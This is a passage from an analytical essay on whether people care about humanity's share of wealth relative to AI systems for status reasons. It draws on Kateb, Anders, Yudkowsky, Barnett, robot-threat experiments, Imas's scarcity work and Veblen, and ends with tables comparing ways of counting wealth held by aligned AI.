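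Someone might want humanity's share to be large only because rich AI systems could be dangerous. That person is worried about losing x and would stop caring about s if they felt safe, so they don't care about humanity's rank for its own sake. People may also judge humanity's standing by something other than wealth. Someone might care that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth without caring whether they own most of it.

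### Equal persons and a superior species

In *Human Dignity*, the political theorist George Kateb (2011) distinguishes "status", the worth of individuals relative to one another, from "stature", the worth of the human species relative to all others. He holds that individuals are equal in status and that humanity ranks above every other species in stature. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his summary: "All individuals are equal; no other species is equal to humanity". Kateb's use of "status" is quite different from the one in this report, because nobody can gain status in his sense by overtaking a neighbour.

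Kateb saw that the species can fare differently from its individual members, writing that what once enhanced the species degraded the masses. The opposite happens in the opening case, where every person gets much richer while the species falls in rank.

Kateb bases humanity's stature on the claim that humans are the only species that is partly non-natural. He thinks language lets people build a second world beside the natural one and makes them free and creative in a way no other animal is. Humans who owned only a tenth of the world could still talk, invent and choose as they do now, so owning less wouldn't by itself lower their stature. An AI system with the same abilities might lower it even if it owned nothing, because humans would no longer be the only ones who had them. Resources matter more for what he calls stewardship, the task of preserving nature as well as knowing and admiring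 it, because it is hard to preserve a forest that somebody else owns.

Two criticisms of Kateb's book also apply to AI. A reviewer in Commonweal objects that if dignity rests on capacities like self-reflective thought, people who excel in those capacities should have more dignity. By the same reasoning, an AI that excelled in them would rank above humanity. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Kateb needed to show only that humans are distinctive, not that they are superior. A better mind of a different kind would end humans' superiority but could leave them as distinctive as before. People who value only humanity's distinctiveness therefore don't hold a positional value about the species, because being distinctive doesn't depend on rank.

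Kateb argues that humanity is the highest species, not that people want it to be. His book shows that a careful thinker can take the rank of the species seriously, but it isn't evidence of how many people do.

### Shame at being born

In 1956, the German philosopher Günther Anders used the term Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth, for how people might feel about falling below their own machines. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, explains it as the shame people feel at the "embarrassingly high quality" of things they have made. A blog post, Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), describes it as shame at having been born instead of made. According to the post, people used to take a shared pride in inventing and manufacturing. Now that industrial technology does so much of this work, they encounter products mainly as goods they can or can't afford, and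 Anders thought such products were more likely to be "proof of one's own insufficiency" than of one's power.

This shame is about rank, and Political Theology also connects it with a "hierarchical transformation" in how humans see themselves. It seems to concern the species as well as the individual, because everyone was born rather than made and nobody can escape that by outdoing other people. But Anders ranked humans and machines by quality, and the machines of 1956 owned nothing. If he was right, people felt this shame while humans held all the world's wealth, so securing a large share of wealth for humanity wouldn't prevent it.

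Public Discourse gives a different account, in which we feel shame because we know that we are persons but find that our own technology has reduced us to things. Nuclear weapons were the main cause in Anders's day. A bomb doesn't outrank anyone, so on this account the complaint is that human life and agency have become so easy to destroy. Anders himself may not have separated these feelings. He wrote that the machine "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame", a line that Desperado Philosophy applies to generative AI.

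Anders offered an interpretation of modern life without data to support it. Reich and Teeny's experiments on creative work suggest that people don't always feel ashamed when they compare themselves with machines.

### Losing the part of main character

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks and promise of advanced AI, comes closer to separating rank from other things. He discusses the Culture, a utopia in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its people live in plenty for about four hundred healthy years, in a society held together by vastly superior AI systems called Minds. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the same technology, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity without any Minds to "usurp the role of main character", and suggests they would prefer it. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch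 and leaves the four human children "along for the ride".

Humans are equally rich in both versions of the Culture, so wealth can't explain a preference for the one without Minds. An imaginary critic in Yudkowsky's essay accuses him of being too small-minded to bear anyone being better than he is. He denies this, and says he already believes the universe contains vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his own. Those distant minds lower humanity's rank as much as a nearby Mind would, so if only the nearby one is a problem, his complaint can't be about rank alone.

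Yudkowsky's concern seems to be mostly about agency and purpose. The Minds, the superintelligences in Banks's Culture novels, "don't need the humans, and yet the humans need to be needed". The Culture's citizens avoid feeling useless by helping less advanced civilisations, but Yudkowsky points out that the Minds could do this better and faster. He wants humans to make their own destiny and eventually grow into Minds themselves. Until then, he would keep superintelligences off the "local playing field", which requires a boundary rather than a majority of the universe's resources.

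A reader who replied to the essay objected that if people could grow into Minds, someone would want to do it at once and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. That might please someone who cared only about humanity's rank, since one of the greatest minds would have been born human, but anyone who wanted their own efforts to matter would have the same complaint as before.

Still, rank may be part of what bothers Yudkowsky. He asks whether readers would like "no higher beings above us", and suggests that future people could have a different emotional makeup that keeps them from feeling overshadowed by greater minds. His comparison can't show how much of the preference is due to rank, because removing the Minds also gives humans more to do and more say over what happens.

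### Experiments on robots as a threat to humanity

Psychologists have tested whether people see robots as a threat to humans as a group. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States videos of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Those who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety (realistic threat) and to human identity and distinctiveness (identity threat).

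The same participants had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically explained part of this difference, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. A robot that can ignore orders is also harder to control, so the experiment changed both how safe and how special people felt. The results suggest that people dislike autonomous robots largely for practical reasons. Identity threat is closer to a concern about humanity's rank, but it is partly about whether humans remain different from robots, and people can want that without wanting to rank above them.

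*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) likewise treats people's control over a situation and their concern for human uniqueness as separate sources of aversion to autonomous technology. People don't always make this distinction themselves. According to Ferrari and colleagues, Kamide and colleagues analysed spontaneous comments from 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday life. Many feared that the robots would serve evil purposes or threaten human relations, human identity and humanity more generally. A threat to humanity in these comments might mean extinction or only a loss of specialness.

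People also seem to change their idea of what a human is when they think about AI. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human traits, ten that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Santoro and Monin report the effect in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total.

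Monin suggested that AI might be "a new reference group", and people do seem to be defending what sets humans apart. But participants didn't decide that the traits humans share with AI matter less, which was the other defence Santoro and Monin had expected. Someone protecting humanity's rank would have good reason to play down logic once machines are good at it, as Tesser's model predicts for individuals. Reading about machines may simply have reminded participants of how humans differ from them.

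Most participants probably didn't think that AI had overtaken humans. Santoro and Monin asked 200 people to rate the capabilities of both, and humans were rated higher on all 20 traits, including computation and memory. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who believe AI has passed them might react more strongly, or, as Santoro and Monin suggest, they might be used to the idea.

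There is more direct evidence of bias in favour of the species. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on how people would treat humanoid robots that seemed indistinguishable from humans in appearance and mind. People still tended to deny that the robots had humanlike capabilities, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to a motive to give humans preferential treatment. This motive differs somewhat from a wish for humans to rank higher, since someone could want humans to be treated better without minding if robots were more capable. But underrating robots protects humanity's rank in ability, at least in the eyes of the person doing it, so this result fits the species reading better than the AI effect does.

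### Whether robots make humans feel like one group

People can care about humanity's decline for humanity's sake only if they think of humans as "us". Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested whether thinking about robots encourages people to see humans this way. They expected differences of race or religion to seem smaller when compared with the difference between humans and machines. They ran six studies with a total of 3,312 participants.

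In one study, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary community and gave out $3,000 in bonuses. When the community was entirely human, they gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When it included robots, the gap was $1.29. In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, as their boss, their doctor or their child's spouse. Participants who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for these roles rated the human groups nearly 8 points higher on a 100-point scale.

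These results don't necessarily mean that people felt closer to humanity, since people may accept almost any human as a son-in-law when the alternative is a robot. The last two studies therefore measured identification with other humans directly. In one, people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, their breakfast, or a time when they were anxious, and then sorted 12 human groups into boxes. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in the same box as themselves than the others did. But writing about robots had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect this was due to chance or to their unusual box-sorting task.

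The final study had 607 participants, including many Black and Hispanic Americans. Some read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking jobs and running for office. All participants then chose one of six pairs of circles, labelled "You" and "Humanity", that overlapped to different degrees. Those who had read about robots chose pairs that overlapped more, by an average of 0.65 steps, and rated other human groups about 5 points higher. The effect was similar across racial groups. However, the text about robots also asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans, which could have hinted at the expected answer.

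Across all six studies, the average reduction in prejudice was small (a standardised difference of 0.26), and the pattern may reverse outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues also examined 37 countries and found that the ones that automated fastest over 42 years had become more prejudiced, partly because of rising unemployment. They suggest that robots unite people when the robots seem like a separate group, as humanoid factory workers might, but not when they seem like ordinary economic change, as self-checkouts do. If so, a trading system that quietly accumulates wealth is unlikely to make people feel that humanity has a rival.

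Identifying with humanity makes it possible to care about its rank as a species, but someone can feel close to all other humans and not care how much robots own. In the bonus study, Jackson and colleagues compared what participants gave to different human groups. Comparing what participants gave to humans with what they gave to robots would have been more relevant to humanity's share.

### A test that changes only humanity's share

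A cleaner test would lower humanity's share of wealth without changing anything else people might object to. Suppose A, B and C have 500, 300 and 200 units of wealth in each of two worlds. In the first world, there is no other wealth, so humanity's share is 100%. In the second, 9,000 AI systems own one unit each, in a distant region that humans could never have reached, so humanity's share is 10%.

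The AI systems' wealth is additional, so humans have lost nothing and missed no chance to gain more. Because the AI systems are out of reach, they can't attack anyone, bid for harbour-front houses or interfere in human decisions. They also don't do anyone's job or solve problems that humans would have liked to solve themselves. Even C is 200 times richer than any single AI system, so on the mixed reading nobody has a reason to feel outranked.

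If people still preferred the first world after accepting all this, they would probably care about humanity's share for its own sake. They would then have a reason to want a large share even if their safety, income and self-government were guaranteed. If they were indifferent, that would suggest that people who dislike AI owning most of the world are worried about something that usually comes with it.

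People may not accept the description, and may still feel uneasy about the AI systems after reading that they can't reach humans. Experimenters could check for this by assigning the 9,000 units to a distant human colony in one version, which would keep humanity's share at 100%, and to aliens in another. People who care about the rank of the species should object to the aliens and the AI systems but not to the colony. If they object only to the AI systems, they may distrust AI in particular, or feel something like Anders's shame at being outdone by human inventions. If they object equally to the colony, that would suggest they dislike any large concentration of wealth outside their own society.

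None of the experiments described above comes very close to testing whether people care about humanity's rank. Perhaps the closest is the job replacement experiment by Granulo and colleagues, because the observers who preferred human replacements to robots had no job of their own at stake, and so no personal status to protect. But they may have preferred humans out of sympathy for the people who would get the work rather than concern for humanity's rank.

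Kateb, Anders and Yudkowsky would have little reason to prefer the first world because of humanity's share. Kateb bases human stature on language and freedom, which humans have in both worlds. Anders was concerned with the superior quality of machines, but these AI systems could be quite simple. Yudkowsky wants superior minds kept away from human affairs, and in this case they are kept away. All three give people reasons to care about humanity's place in the world, but they offer little support for measuring that place by wealth.

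Even if many people preferred the first world, the preference might be too weak to matter much. One way to measure it is to ask how much wealth people would give up to raise humanity's share from 10% to 50%. Everyone would have to pay the same percentage, so that nobody's place among other humans changed. Suppose someone would accept a cut of 10% but no more. If v is logarithmic, with the weight β₁ used earlier, then

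w(50%) − w(10%) = β₁ ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105β₁

Becoming ten times richer is worth 2.30β₁, or about 22 times as much. This person would still welcome the opening case unless the fall from 100% to 50% bothered them far more than the fall from 50% to 10%. Also asking about shares of 49% and 51% would show whether they cared about every percentage point or only about humanity being ahead.

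## Whether AI systems will become social peers, and so rivals

The AI systems in that test live where no human will ever meet them. In *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett suggests that AI systems could instead eventually make up the great majority of people's social contacts. If he is right, the mixed reading will be true of many ordinary people, whether or not they care how humans rank as a species.

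Barnett's argument needs three premises. AI systems must be able to have every quality that makes someone a good friend or competitor, people must come to accept them as peers, and peers must compete with each other for status. Barnett argues for the first two but mostly assumes the third. He lists social competitors alongside friends and romantic partners, as though anyone who became one would become the others.

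### Whether an AI could be good company

Many people say they could never see an AI as a real friend. Barnett thinks they are really doubting what AI can do. He conceded that the language models of the time had poor long-term memory, which ruled out a meaningful relationship over many years, but he expected this to change. Later systems could have courage, empathy and a good sense of humour, and developers could train them to be more patient than any human friend.

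One reader replied that such friends would be too pliable and have no lives of their own. Training them to seem more independent wouldn't help, because they would then be independent only in ways their users liked. Barnett answered that if customers want friends who are independent in the way humans are, companies will have a reason to build them. The reader doubted there would be much demand, since people who want authentic friends already have human ones. It is also unclear how anyone would train for independence, because training needs a measurable target.

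People may enjoy the company of an AI that always goes along with their wishes, but an opponent that tries only as hard as they want isn't really competing with them. The AI systems that sell best as companions may therefore make the poorest rivals. A system that ran a business on its own behalf would be a more serious competitor, but most people would never get to know it socially.

### The friend who was a robot all along

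To show that people could accept an AI as a peer, Barnett asks readers to imagine discovering that their closest friend has always been a robot. He suspects that most people would be very confused but would still care about the friend, because the shared memories and emotional connection would remain.

This is persuasive about an existing friendship, but that friendship began with years in which one friend believed the other was human. People who befriend an AI will usually know what it is from the start. Another reader compared discovering that a friend is an AI to learning that a friend is a psychopath who only simulates feelings, which would damage the friendship even if the friend had never behaved badly. That reader would ask a human friend for shelter from an authoritarian government but wouldn't ask an AI, because an overnight update could turn it into something else without any visible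 sign.

People may also reject AI companions without a good reason. One reply pointed to nuclear power, which the public turned against despite its advantages, and predicted a similar distaste for artificial minds. But some people already have romantic attachments to AI, and Barnett predicted a slow change in attitudes, like the spread of smartphones. It seems likely that many people will accept AI systems as friends and many others won't.

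The robot case gives Barnett less support on rivalry. Suppose the friend had also beaten you at tennis every week for ten years. After learning he was a robot, you might love him as much as before but stop minding the losses, because losing to a robot reveals little about your own talent. Goethals and Darley's version of the similarity hypothesis predicts this. Affection can survive the discovery because it depends on what you have been through together. Envy is less likely to survive, since it often depends on thinking you might have done as well in the other person's place.

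Someone can accept an AI as a friend without counting it as a rival, as people often do with a parent or an old teacher. Tesser's model complicates this, because most human friends are better than you at only a few of the things you take pride in, while an AI friend that was better at everything would outdo you in all of them.

### Contests that AI would always win

Several readers doubted that AI systems would enter human status contests even if people liked them. One argued that AI systems would win every time, so there would be no real contest, just as toddlers playing basketball against professional all-stars wouldn't really be competing.

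People can lose to a rival they never chose to compete with. Suppose a man's closest friend starts spending her evenings with an AI because it is funnier and more patient than he is. He may never have compared himself with it, but she has, and he is no longer her favourite company. His loss is worse because he could never win her back by being funnier. Status includes the esteem of others, so people cannot entirely choose their rivals.

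This is probably the best support for Barnett's last premise, and if AI systems become most people's main companions, such losses will be common. But it gives little reason to want a large human share of resources. The AI that took the man's place may own nothing, and humans owning 90% of the world instead of 10% wouldn't bring his friend back.

Another reply to Barnett was that people earn status by doing something impressive within the rules, not just by being the best. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't have high status, and neither do athletes who take performance-enhancing drugs. People would see being an AI as an unfair advantage, so they would bar AI systems from their contests, much as sports separate competitors by sex and weight. Even without a ban, people would expect an AI to do better than humans and wouldn't be impressed when it did.

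The record of chess and Go since machines took the lead supports this reply. The reply works less well for status that comes from wealth or power, which people don't always have to win fairly. People seek the good opinion of an heir who can give them jobs or lend them money, even if he has achieved nothing. Deep Blue could only play chess, but an AI system that owned a great deal could do people favours, and they might start to treat it as important for the same reason. Its status would then depend on its resources, so this kind of rivalry does bear on humanity's share.

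Separate contests don't always stop comparison. Footballers in a lower division and their fans know that a higher one exists. A contest for humans only could also feel like a lower division if the audience cared more about results than about who achieved them. For example, the public mostly wants medical research to produce cures, so an award for the best human researcher might seem like a consolation prize if AI systems were making all the important discoveries.

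### AI as rival, audience or inferior

An AI can affect someone's status without being their rival. It might be part of the audience whose esteem gives people status, or an inferior whose low rank makes everyone else's look higher. The same system could have more than one of these roles, just as you can want both to impress your boss and to have their job.

If AI systems were only an audience, humans would compete with each other for the systems' approval, like courtiers seeking a king's favour. The human-only reading could still be true, because everyone's rivals would be human even though AI systems did the ranking. People might resent being judged by AI systems, but a larger human share would improve their status only if it changed whom the systems favoured.

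Approval from an AI may not be worth much. If every AI companion tells its user that they are the cleverest person it knows, the compliment doesn't distinguish anybody. Users might still enjoy the praise, but it wouldn't raise their standing with anyone else. Approval would be worth more from an AI that admired few people and whose judgment others respected. Such an AI could also admire other AI systems more than any human, and people who wanted its esteem would then have AI rivals.

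Affection from AI might also make people care less about rank. One reply to Barnett suggested that people become fixated on status because they feel insecure, and that AI friends could make them feel safe, loved and respected. They might then largely lose interest in getting ahead, like a parent absorbed in family life. Somebody objected that about half the population will always be more insecure than average. That is true, but those people need not be very insecure, just as nobody need be starving in a well-fed population where half are hungrier than average. If AI friends did have this effect, the function g in the earlier formula would flatten for everyone, and status would give people less reason to want a large share on any of the three readings.

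### Beings made to fill the bottom ranks

Video games already let people beat AI opponents and feel like winners without any human having to lose. Bjartus Tomas's "Rubber Souls" proposal would extend this to all of social life. Somebody has to be at the bottom of any ranking of humans, so he suggests creating "underpeople" who have no moral worth, perhaps because they aren't conscious, to serve as a permanent underclass.

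Like the 9,000 poor AI systems in the earlier example, underpeople would lift even the lowest human above most of the group. The humans' ranking relative to each other wouldn't change, so someone in second place who wanted to be first would gain nothing. The proposal can help only people who care about what share of the group ranks below them, and only if they count the underpeople as part of the group.

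Its defenders give two reasons to think people would. The first is that people build their self-worth by comparing themselves with others in their social circle, not with the whole world. An emperor of the universe would do little harm to the self-esteem of anyone whose friends never mentioned him, and a few underpeople in someone's social circle could likewise do a lot for that person's self-esteem. Social circles might also become more local in the far future. For a mind that ran a billion times faster than ours, light would travel only about a kilometre in what felt like an hour, so distant communities would struggle to keep in touch and would form their own hierarchies.

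The other reason is that people are bad at telling who is a person. Evolution couldn't have given us an exact test for humanity, so we rely on rough cues and have treated animals, objects and chatbots as human. Designers could build underpeople to trigger these cues more strongly than real humans do and to be happy with their place. Many people might find the idea repulsive at first, but those whom other humans esteem least would have a strong reason to try it.

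One objection is that the machines in farms and factories are already an underclass without moral worth, and nobody feels important for outranking a machine. Underpeople would have to resemble humans much more closely than these machines do, and be good enough at things for beating them to count.

Because the underpeople resemble persons, anyone who responds to them as persons when they lose is also likely to pity them. Users would have to believe in the underpeople enough to enjoy outranking them, but not enough to feel cruel. If the designers were wrong and the underpeople were conscious, the pity would be justified.

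Critics also think the proposal reflects the tastes of the people who discuss it more than human nature, and that living this way would make people worse. In practice, humans judge each other partly by the company they keep, so someone who spent their days with AI systems built to flatter them and lose to them could fall further in other people's esteem. The proposal might then work only for people who had given up on that esteem.

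The argument about rough cues, if it holds, works in both directions. If a weak AI can raise people's standing because they can't help seeing it as a person, a strong and wealthy AI can lower their standing for the same reason. Defenders of "Rubber Souls" could answer that people would let weak AIs into their social circles and keep strong ones out. That might be possible with AI friends, but it would be harder with an AI employer or landlord.

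### When "human" no longer marks off a group

Barnett's second argument doesn't depend on anyone befriending an AI. He expects people to improve their minds, first with genetic changes and brain implants and soon afterwards by moving them onto computers. They could then enlarge their minds, add new abilities and copy themselves to form "clans". He thinks it absurd to think such beings would still be preoccupied with status games, especially against ordinary humans, who would be far less capable.

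It isn't clear that enhanced people would lose interest in status. One reader argued that extra intelligence must eventually bring diminishing benefits, while a contest for status can absorb any amount of resources. Enhanced people might therefore end up spending more on status. They might even have enhanced themselves to get ahead of other people.

Barnett's argument is stronger on who belongs to the comparison group. People who compare themselves only with other humans would have to decide whether an uploaded mind still counted as human. If it did, they might wonder why an AI with similar abilities and a similar way of life didn't. Another reader raised this question and added that a game against a digital person with a thousand times one's own computing power wouldn't be enjoyable, whatever we called the opponent.

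Enhanced humans could be more painful rivals than AI systems. A colleague with an implant is the same age as you and went to a similar school, so her success shows what you might have achieved with the same implant. One reader imagined a future society with many tiers, with unmodified humans at the bottom and the first human-level AI systems one tier up, alongside enhanced humans. The reader thought a romance might cross one tier but not several. If rivalry has similar limits, as Festinger's hypothesis suggests, unmodified humans would compare themselves with the tier just above them and ignore those higher up.

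Enhancement also makes humanity's share harder to define. Suppose uploaded people own 90% of the world and unmodified people own 1%. If uploads are human, humanity's share is at least 91%, but most unmodified people have very low status on the human-only reading. If uploads aren't human, humanity's share falls whenever a rich person uploads, even though no wealth has changed hands. Someone who wanted humanity to have a large share for the sake of status would need to say which group they meant, and would probably find they meant people like themselves.

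### Status from human time and human-made goods

According to some economic arguments, AI could make humans more important to each other's status. When machines can make nearly everything cheaply, owning things may no longer show status, and people may compete instead for what only humans can supply.

If everybody had a machine that could make any product for nothing, designer trainers wouldn't distinguish their owner, because any neighbour could have an identical pair. But each person would still have only 24 hours in a day, so a suit that took a tailor 60 hours to make would show that its owner could command 60 hours of another person's life. People who wanted status would therefore still want human work, and to get it they would have to offer something scarce in return, often their own work.

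Such a world would still have inequality, because an hour of a famous tailor's time would be worth more than an hour of an unknown tailor's. The argument fails if people can copy themselves into clans, since human time would then be as plentiful as everything else. Buyers would also need a way to tell which goods a human had made. Some shirtmakers already offer embroidered initials on machine-made shirts, which makes them look more handmade.

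In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes a related argument with more evidence. He predicts growth in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that humans are "naturally scarce". As machines make other goods cheaper, people will have more to spend in this sector, and Imas thinks demand there will be hard to satisfy because some of it depends on what other people have.

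Two sets of experiments support the comparative part. In one, Imas and Kristof Madarasz told buyers that a random group of people would be unable to get a product. This roughly doubled what buyers were willing to pay for the same product. Buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no reason to think the product was better. Imas concludes that people simply like having what others can't have, which is close to a positional value.

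The excluded people in these experiments were human. Nobody knows whether buyers would also pay more for something that AI systems wanted and couldn't have. An experiment that excluded AI agents acting on their own behalf would be a fairly direct test of the mixed reading. If excluding them didn't change what buyers would pay, that would suggest that people enjoy exclusivity only when it excludes other humans.

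In Imas's later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that the researchers described as involving different amounts of AI. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the difference to AI work seeming endlessly reproducible even when only one copy exists. These are percentage gains, so they don't show how much more people would pay for human art overall. But they suggest that human-made goods are better status markers, though an exclusive AI-made print still has some value as a status marker.

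This preference may not extend to goods that people don't buy for exclusivity. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers paid no more for a computer game when they knew that a human had designed it. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, and the ratio was much larger for things like education, entertainment and eating out. But much of Imas's relational sector has little to do with status. A patient may want a human nurse for her warmth, without caring whether the neighbours have one too, so growth in spending on human services wouldn't show how much people were competing for rank.

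The economist Philip Trammell, replying under Imas's essay, doubts that spending will shift towards human work in the long run. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on such work since the Dark Ages, so someone studying the spending of rich people in medieval England would have predicted far more demand for minstrels than there is today. People are now hundreds of times richer, but they still spend almost none of their income on human performers. He thinks this is because inventors kept producing new things to buy.

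Imas responds to the historical evidence by arguing that machine-made goods prevailed while most households were still short of money, and that this could change once the basics are cheap. He also claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, even if its share of total income falls. Trammell's objection seems stronger against forecasts about the whole economy than against the argument about status, because people need only a few good markers to tell who ranks where. But future markers could also be things nobody has invented yet, and some may depend on land, energy or computing power, which Imas accepts could stay scarce too.

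AI wealth would affect these markers differently. If people show their rank with land, rich AI systems can buy it and keep it for good. When the marker is human time, AI systems that wanted some could bid up a tailor's rates, and human customers might have to settle for fewer suits. But the money would go to the tailor, who would have more time to sell the next day.

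## Whether resources held by aligned AI count toward the status of the people it serves

So far, the AI systems that bid against humans for land or a tailor's time have mostly acted for themselves, whereas an aligned AI would bid on behalf of someone else. If A's AI buys a harbour-front house, the neighbours might regard either A or the AI as the new owner.

The choice between these descriptions can greatly change humanity's share without moving any wealth. Suppose again that A, B and C hold 1,000 of the world's 10,000 units and AI systems hold 9,000, but that all the systems serve the three humans. Humanity's share is 100% if the systems' holdings count as the humans' own, and 10% if they don't. Humans who kept their influence in the way the strategy-stealing assumption describes would probably have AI systems invest and bargain for them, so most human wealth could come to be held this way.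 The definition of humanity's share doesn't settle whether to count these holdings, because an AI that faithfully serves people who can't control it is neither under human control nor acting for itself.

### Servants, wives and guests

One person's idleness can raise another's standing. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, Veblen described rich households that kept servants to do almost nothing useful. The servants' idleness, which he called vicarious leisure, showed that the master could pay for time and training without getting any product in return. Servants who made nothing were therefore evidence of more wealth than slaves who made goods. Households preferred footmen to maids for visible duties partly because footmen cost more. A footman who waited at table like a ploughman embarrassed his master, because it looked as if the master couldn't afford a trained one.

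Dependants could also consume on the master's behalf, for example by wearing livery or living in spacious quarters. Veblen adds that guests at a feast, even rivals, consumed on their host's behalf and witnessed his wealth at the same time. In the lower middle class of his own day, he saw husbands who had no leisure themselves working hard so that their wives could be visibly idle, and the household's good name belonged to the husband.

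The display had to "point plainly to the master" to earn him credit. Retainers lived near their patron so that everyone could see who paid for them. When the audience grew too large for this to work, patrons had them wear badges and uniforms.

An AI that trades in the name of a numbered company doesn't reveal whom it serves. If nobody knows, its fortune can't raise its principal's standing with other people, though the principal may enjoy the thought of it. An AI that bids at art auctions in its principal's name is much more like a footman in livery, because other people can see whom it serves.

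Footmen also impressed people because their time, like the tailor's, was scarce. An AI assistant that everyone can have for a few pounds a month isn't scarce, but the property an AI holds and the computing power it runs on would be, and these could impress people as footmen did. The nearest modern equivalent might be a data centre that spends all day on one man's trivial requests.

Veblen's account fits only an AI that people regard as a dependant. He wrote that "the leisure of the servant is not his own leisure", but this would not apply in the same way to a servant with his own fortune. If people came to see a rich AI as a person in its own right, they might see the human it serves as well connected, but they would be less likely to think of its money as that human's.

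People who live in comfort on what an AI provides, but have no say over it, can also look more like the footman than the master, because their ease would display the AI's wealth. Veblen called his outline of domestic service "somewhat idealized and diagrammatic", and he supported it with anecdotes, not measurements. It offers a plausible way for an AI's holdings to raise someone's status, but doesn't show by how much.

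### Four ties between people and resources

The master of Veblen's household owned the goods, gave the orders, enjoyed the results and got the credit. Legal ownership, control, benefit and credit usually go together for an ordinary person's savings too, but lawyers have long had ways of separating them.

In a trust, trustees own and manage property for a beneficiary. When a bank is the trustee of a family's billion-dollar fortune, people regard the heiress as the billionaire, not the bank, even if she can't sell any of the shares. Her status therefore seems to come mostly from benefiting from the wealth rather than controlling it. She may get less respect than someone who earned the money, and her position would look less secure if the trustees could stop paying her.

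A donor who sets up a charitable foundation gives up both ownership of the money and its benefits but keeps the credit for giving it. The encyclopedia.com entry on Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* treats philanthropy as another form of vicarious consumption and gives the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie's libraries as an example. Readers at these libraries consume what Carnegie's money provides, and their use of it still brings honour to his name a century after his death.

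Some founders keep the power to direct a company after giving up ownership. The best-documented case is Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA. According to *Foundation Ownership at IKEA* (2023), he divided the business into three groups in the 1980s. Foundations came to own two of them, which held most of the stores and the brand, and his family owned the third, Ikano.

Bloomberg and Forbes disagreed about how much of IKEA's value to count as Kamprad's wealth. Forbes put his fortune at only $3 billion in 2012, after lawyers showed that a foundation owned IKEA, as The Local (2012) reports. By 2016 the two lists were further apart, with Bloomberg at $42 billion and Forbes at less than $1 billion. According to Trusted Insight's *Billionaire lists are battling to feed a hunger for rankings* (2016), Forbes said that the wealth was in structures "beyond his control". When Kamprad died in 2018, Bloomberg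 ranked him eighth in the world with $58.7 billion. Financial Advisor's *What's Going To Happen To Ikea Founder's Billions?* explains that Bloomberg credited him with the fortune because he controlled the whole structure, even though the foundation behind most of the stores "owns itself".

If that report is right, both lists used the power to direct as the test and differed on whether Kamprad had it. Benefit would have been a hard test to apply, since Kowitt (2015), in *Ingvar's Empire*, tried to work out who gained financially from the structure and couldn't. Control was also hard for outsiders to see. DW (2011) reported a Swedish documentary's claim that Kamprad, who had long said his family no longer controlled IKEA, was running it through an undisclosed foundation in Liechtenstein. He admitted that the foundation existed but said it had done nothing wrong. Unlike a livery, a secret foundation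 hides whatever power it gives its founder, so other people can't admire him for it.

Counting by control also produced an odd result when Kamprad died. His heirs kept Ikano, with total assets of about $10 billion, but nobody inherited his position. The stores operated as usual, yet the fortune that Bloomberg had counted as his no longer counted as anyone's. If an AI kept investing under the same instructions after its principal died, humanity's share would fall in the same way.

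Legal ownership alone seems to add the least to a person's status in these cases. The trustee legally owns the money but isn't admired for it, and Carnegie and Kamprad kept much of their standing after giving up ownership. Which of the other three ties matters most seems to depend on what people admire someone for.

### Four kinds of aligned AI

An aligned AI could leave its principal with any combination of these ties. In the next example, A, B and C still hold 500, 300 and 200 units themselves. Four AI systems serve humans in different ways, and a fifth serves only itself.

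| What the AI does | Units it holds | Legal owner | Who directs it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys A | 2,000 | A | A | A |
| Invests for B, who can't follow or overrule it | 2,000 | B | The AI | B |
| Serves humanity at large | 3,000 | A foundation that owns itself | The AI | A, B and C equally |
| Holds property in its own name but follows C's instructions | 1,000 | The AI | C | C |
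| Acts on its own account | 1,000 | The AI | The AI | The AI |

We assume that people give humans full credit for what they manage themselves, half for what an AI earns on their instructions, and none for anything else. The next table shows what each person has, and humanity's share, if only one tie counts.

| What counts as a person's | A | B | C | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what no AI holds | 500 | 300 | 200 | 10% |
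| What they legally own | 2,500 | 2,300 | 200 | 50% |
| What they can direct | 2,500 | 300 | 1,200 | 40% |
| What benefits them | 3,500 | 3,300 | 2,200 | 90% |
| What they get credit for | 1,500 | 300 | 700 | 25% |

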